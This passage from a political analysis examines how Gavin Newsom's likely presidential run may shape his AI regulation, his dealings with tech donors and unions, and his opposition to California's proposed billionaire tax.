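His candidacy may also depend on Kamala Harris, the former vice president. In mid-September he said he would stay out of the race if she ran, according to CBS News' *Newsom tells CNN's Jake Tapper he would not run for president* (2026). He said in the same interview that a contest between them would be "mutual assured destruction", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Newsom says he won't run for president if Kamala Harris runs* (2026). If Harris runs and he keeps his word, most of the campaign pressure on his AI policy will disappear.

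### What voters think about AI

Polls give any candidate a reason to favour stricter rules. Most voters in the NBC poll that Walters cited said AI and data centers mattered to their vote, and most Americans in Gallup's poll wanted protection from AI even if that meant somewhat less innovation.

Neither result is specific to jobs or to Democratic primary voters. The NBC question also combines AI with data centers, which people may dislike because of noise or electricity bills. Still, Curi noted that politicians in both parties were using hostility to data centers against their opponents, so a tougher line on AI probably wouldn't hurt Newsom in a general election.

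Bloomberg Law reported that the union leaders who gave Newsom their ultimatum in February argued he could not run a successful presidential campaign without limiting AI at work. That is a stronger claim than the polls support, and the leaders had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but Newsom would need their volunteers in the early primary states.

### Who has given what

Technology companies can offer money instead. AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million on California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Meta spent about three quarters of that. It moved $20 million into a committee that supports candidates who want fewer AI regulations. Meta and Google also gave $5 million each to another committee, California Leads, whose only other funder was the venture capital firm SV Angel.

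The spending grew in 2026. *'Woke up the sleeping giant'* (2026) reported in February that technology founders, investors and companies had put at least $115 million into new California efforts in about a month. By May, industry-backed independent groups had committed at least $40 million to legislative races alone, according to Fortune (2026).

Almost none of this money could help Newsom directly, because he was not on the ballot, but it could affect him through the legislature. Catherine Bracy, who runs TechEquity, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation, told CalMatters that the money had a "chilling effect" even on legislators who had not received any, because they worried that the companies might spend it against them. If legislators are afraid to pass a bill, it never reaches Newsom, and he does not have to choose between the companies and the unions.

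When a company gives to a charity or other nonprofit at an official's request, California calls it a behested payment. In 2025 Meta made 34 of these payments, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of officials who included Newsom and legislators from both parties. CalMatters gave one total for all these officials, which doesn't show how much Meta gave at Newsom's request. His spokesperson, Izzy Gardon, said that such contributions "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making."

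Anthropic's lobbying in Sacramento cost less than 1% of what Meta spent on state politics in 2025. That comparison leaves out any campaign contributions by Anthropic or its employees. Even so, if Newsom had been buying software to please the biggest spenders in state politics, he would have started with Google, which sells a competing assistant.

The clearest link between a donor, AI and the 2028 race is a promise to boost Newsom from Chris Larsen, the billionaire co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. In Politico's *Billionaire Chris Larsen says he will boost Newsom 'any way we can'* (2026), Larsen said that Newsom "gets the balance right between tech and the broader community", and that AI would make this balance harder to strike. Politico also found other Democratic donors in Silicon Valley rallying to Newsom early.

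This supports part of Semafor's claim, since it shows that Newsom has technology donors to lose, but it does not show that he changed a decision in order to keep them. Larsen may have liked what Newsom was already doing, and donors usually give to politicians they agree with.

### The billionaire tax

Newsom faced his starkest choice between wealthy technology executives and much of the left over a proposed tax. Proposition 40, on the November 2026 ballot, would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion. Someone worth $10 billion would have owed $500 million. SEIU-UHW, a health care workers' union, sponsored the measure, and 90% of the money would have gone to health care.

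By December 2025, Newsom was "vehemently opposing" the proposed billionaire tax, according to CalMatters. He then tried to keep the measure off the ballot through private negotiations, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). In June 2026 the union offered to cut the rate to 2%, but his office still considered the tax fundamentally flawed, and the talks failed. On 9 October he endorsed a rival measure, Proposition 42 (CalMatters, *Gavin Newsom backs measure to kill the billionaire tax*, 2026).

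He won on both. About 52% of voters rejected the tax, and a narrow majority approved Proposition 42, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Proposition 42 bans new state taxes on people's financial assets. SEIU-UHW has talked of trying again in 2028, but it would first have to persuade voters to undo the ban, because the legislature cannot override it.

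Technology money helped a great deal in defeating the billionaire tax. Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave more than $100 million. The Miami Herald described Brin as a friend of Newsom since Newsom's time as mayor of San Francisco. That friendship doesn't show that Brin's contribution caused Newsom's position or the reverse, and wanting to avoid the tax was a much simpler motive for Brin.

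Newsom's own argument was that the tax would drive rich people away and cost the state money in the long run. Economists disagreed about that:

- **Hoover Institution:** A paper from this think tank estimated that the tax would raise about $30 billion but leave the state $38.9 billion worse off once it had lost income tax from departing billionaires.
- **National Bureau of Economic Research:** A paper co-written by one of the measure's drafters estimated that the tax could raise about $100 billion. It put billionaires' state income tax at only $3.2 billion a year.
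- **Legislative Analyst's Office:** The state's nonpartisan budget adviser expected tens of billions of dollars over several years, and a possible continuing loss of less than $1 billion a year.

By the analyst's figures, the losses would take more than 20 years to cancel out the money raised. Newsom's fear was still reasonable, because Brin and Google's other co-founder, Larry Page, had started moving out of California before the date the tax would have applied. But the budget case was not strong enough to force his decision.

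His endorsement of Proposition 42 is harder to explain by the budget alone, since a governor can oppose one badly designed tax without wanting to ban every future one. But he had a tactical reason to endorse it, because courts could have blocked the billionaire tax if both measures had passed and Proposition 42 had received more votes.

Newsom instead proposed a federal minimum tax on people with a net worth of at least $100 million. This would address his main objection, because a billionaire cannot escape a federal tax by moving to another state. It also suits a presidential candidate, since he can tell voters he wants to tax the rich while his donors would pay nothing under the proposal until Congress passes it.

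The California Teachers Association also opposed the tax, so the dispute is not simply between unions and companies. But Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna campaigned for the tax, and Newsom risked annoying their supporters just before a primary in which he might need them.

### What his likely rivals are offering

Unlike Newsom, Khanna, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, supports the tax. He called Proposition 40 "the most important ballot initiative in America", and the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman withdrew his support for Khanna in response. *Democrats keep coming to South Carolina to stump for midterm candidates* (Kinnard, 2026) listed Khanna among the Democrats thinking about a 2028 campaign. If both men run, Newsom will face a Californian rival who can accuse him of siding with billionaires.

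Newsom's competition on AI safety comes from Harris and from JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois. Harris called for slowing the development of advanced AI in the week of Newsom's September order, according to Curi. That went further than anything Newsom had proposed by then. His November plan would let the state cap AI systems that design their own successors, but it would not slow the whole field.

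Pritzker can point to an Illinois law that, unlike California's September laws, requires outside checks. He promoted it on the day Newsom issued his order. Trump had said that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and Pritzker said the same day that Trump was "neither of those things".

The purchase of Claude would not set Newsom apart from several other possible candidates. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, who has also visited South Carolina, has a partnership with Anthropic. Governor Josh Shapiro's Pennsylvania buys from OpenAI. Neither governor could easily attack Newsom for buying from an AI company, but Khanna, Harris or Pritzker could.

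### AI as an argument against Trump

Newsom has mostly used AI policy to attack the president. In December 2025, after Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws, Newsom accused him and his AI adviser, David Sacks, of "running a con" (Governor of California, *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, 2025). When Newsom signed his order on AI contracts in March 2026, Axios wrote that he was positioning himself as "the inverse of President Trump on AI." The clause on federal supply-chain labels, which he wrote after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, fit that positioning well.

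Trump gave Newsom more to criticise in the autumn. On 29 September the president announced an accord under which leading AI companies would "self-police", the term used in the headline of the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Newsom also opposed the White House's demand that people call AI "super intelligence", as Combs reported in *Typos and anger* (2026). Opposing a new name is easy for a governor, and no AI company is likely to hold it against him.

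On 18 November, Newsom went to Washington to release his plan for mandatory AI safety standards, although the state legislature in Sacramento would have to pass it. He accused Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as 'Template' for Washington* (2026), linked the launch to his likely presidential campaign.

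*Huge* (AJ, 2026), an item in a newsletter for Newsom's fans, reports that the audience included national political and technology reporters. Newsom told them that the plan was "a template for how we should be doing it federally as well" and that he was already working with California legislators on bills. A day later the Governor of California published a collection of praise under a headline about "leaders from across the country".

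Newsom's choice to make his case in Washington is probably the best piece of evidence that his expected run affects how he presents AI policy. He had a policy reason to be there, because one federal law would cover every American developer, but he could have argued for such a law from Sacramento.

His contrast with Trump is also weaker than it sounds. Newsom said the federal government had failed to create "any form of meaningful AI oversight", but Trump's accord includes internal and external reviews. The accord is voluntary, as is the outside verification that Newsom signed into law in September. California has binding rules in SB 53, but the compulsory testing he praised in Washington is still a proposal.

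### Which way the run pulls him

Semafor thought the expected run gave Newsom a reason to avoid offending powerful companies and donors. CalMatters had made a fuller case in December 2025, citing his long friendship with technology leaders, a state budget that depends on their gains, and donors who could be useful in 2028. It also said the AI bills he signed tended to be ones advocates had negotiated with the companies.

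CalMatters reported that Newsom was harder on law firms and universities that sought Trump's favour than on technology executives who did the same. He attacked the law firms and universities for "selling out", and threatened to take state money from California universities that signed agreements with the president. When technology executives courted Trump, he called it "fiduciary", meaning that they owed it to their shareholders. He did describe Apple's exemption from tariffs as "crony capitalism", but said he did not much begrudge its chief executive, Tim Cook, for getting it. Newsom might talk this way because he wants the executives' donations, or because as governor he needs their taxes.

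The opposite reading is that unions, voters and rivals are pulling him towards regulation. A third is that he does not have to choose, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been asking for some rules themselves. No single reading fits all of his decisions.

| Decision | Reading it fits best | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes of SB 7 and the chatbot bill, October 2025 | Towards the companies | He had vetoed a strict AI bill in 2024 too |
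| Claude deal, June 2026 | Towards the companies, weakly | Rivals could bid, and OpenAI later got a similar deal |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, September 2026 | Both at once | Legislators started work on them in 2025 |
| September order on a kill switch | Both at once | The summer's accidents gave him a separate reason |
| Worker laws, September 2026 | Towards regulation | Amendments had met many of his objections |
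| Endorsement of Proposition 42, October 2026 | Towards the companies | He had opposed the tax for at least ten months |
| November plan | Towards regulation | It binds nobody yet |

The third reading best explains the laws on frontier AI. When the leading developers endorse a bill, Newsom can sign it, tell primary voters that he has regulated AI, and keep his donors. The arrangement also suits the companies. In October, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for Democrats to control Congress, so they had a reason to stay on good terms with a possible Democratic president.

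Newsom's expected presidential run explains less about the worker laws, which mostly impose costs on employers and hardly any on AI developers. But the billionaire tax would have cost some of the AI industry's founders a great deal of money, and he opposed it even after the union offered to cut it by more than half. So he has been most willing to accept strict rules when someone other than the AI industry pays for them. The tax is only one case, and he had other reasons to dislike it, but it deserves more weight than the Claude deal in any argument about donors.

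The November plan would break this pattern if it became law, because Anthropic and OpenAI would bear much of the cost. Newsom is unlikely to have to sign it, though. He could be campaigning on the plan while Becerra deals with the companies' objections.

### After January 2027

Once Newsom leaves office, he will have no say in whether California buys Claude or how it regulates Anthropic. A company that wants a veto, a contract or a mild rule from the state will have to go to Becerra. Some technology donors had already begun supporting him. After their preferred candidate, Matt Mahan, lost the primary, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, and Snap's co-founder Evan Spiegel each gave Becerra the maximum of $39,200, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race* (2026).

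Newsom will still have a stake in how California is governed after he leaves office. Axios' *California's ugly succession war hangs over Gavin Newsom* (2026) reported that he wanted a competent successor he could work with in 2027 and 2028, because Republicans will attack his record in the state. If a department's use of Claude went badly wrong in 2027, reporters would ask both Newsom and Becerra about it.

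AI companies may also have more to gain from Newsom as a presidential candidate than as governor. A president can affect a supplier's business far more than California can, as when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. A company could therefore donate to Newsom's campaign because it hopes for federal contracts and favorable rules, not because he arranged a discount for California.

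Outsiders should find that money easier to track. Presidential candidates must report the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle, so filings will show how much employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have given, but not why they gave.

Newsom's motives may also become a little clearer. As governor, he could say that he went easy on technology companies to protect the state budget. As a candidate, he will still want donations but will no longer have a state budget to balance. Semafor's reading will become more plausible if he stops mentioning the cap on self-improvement once he is raising money, and less plausible if he keeps demanding it after the companies object.
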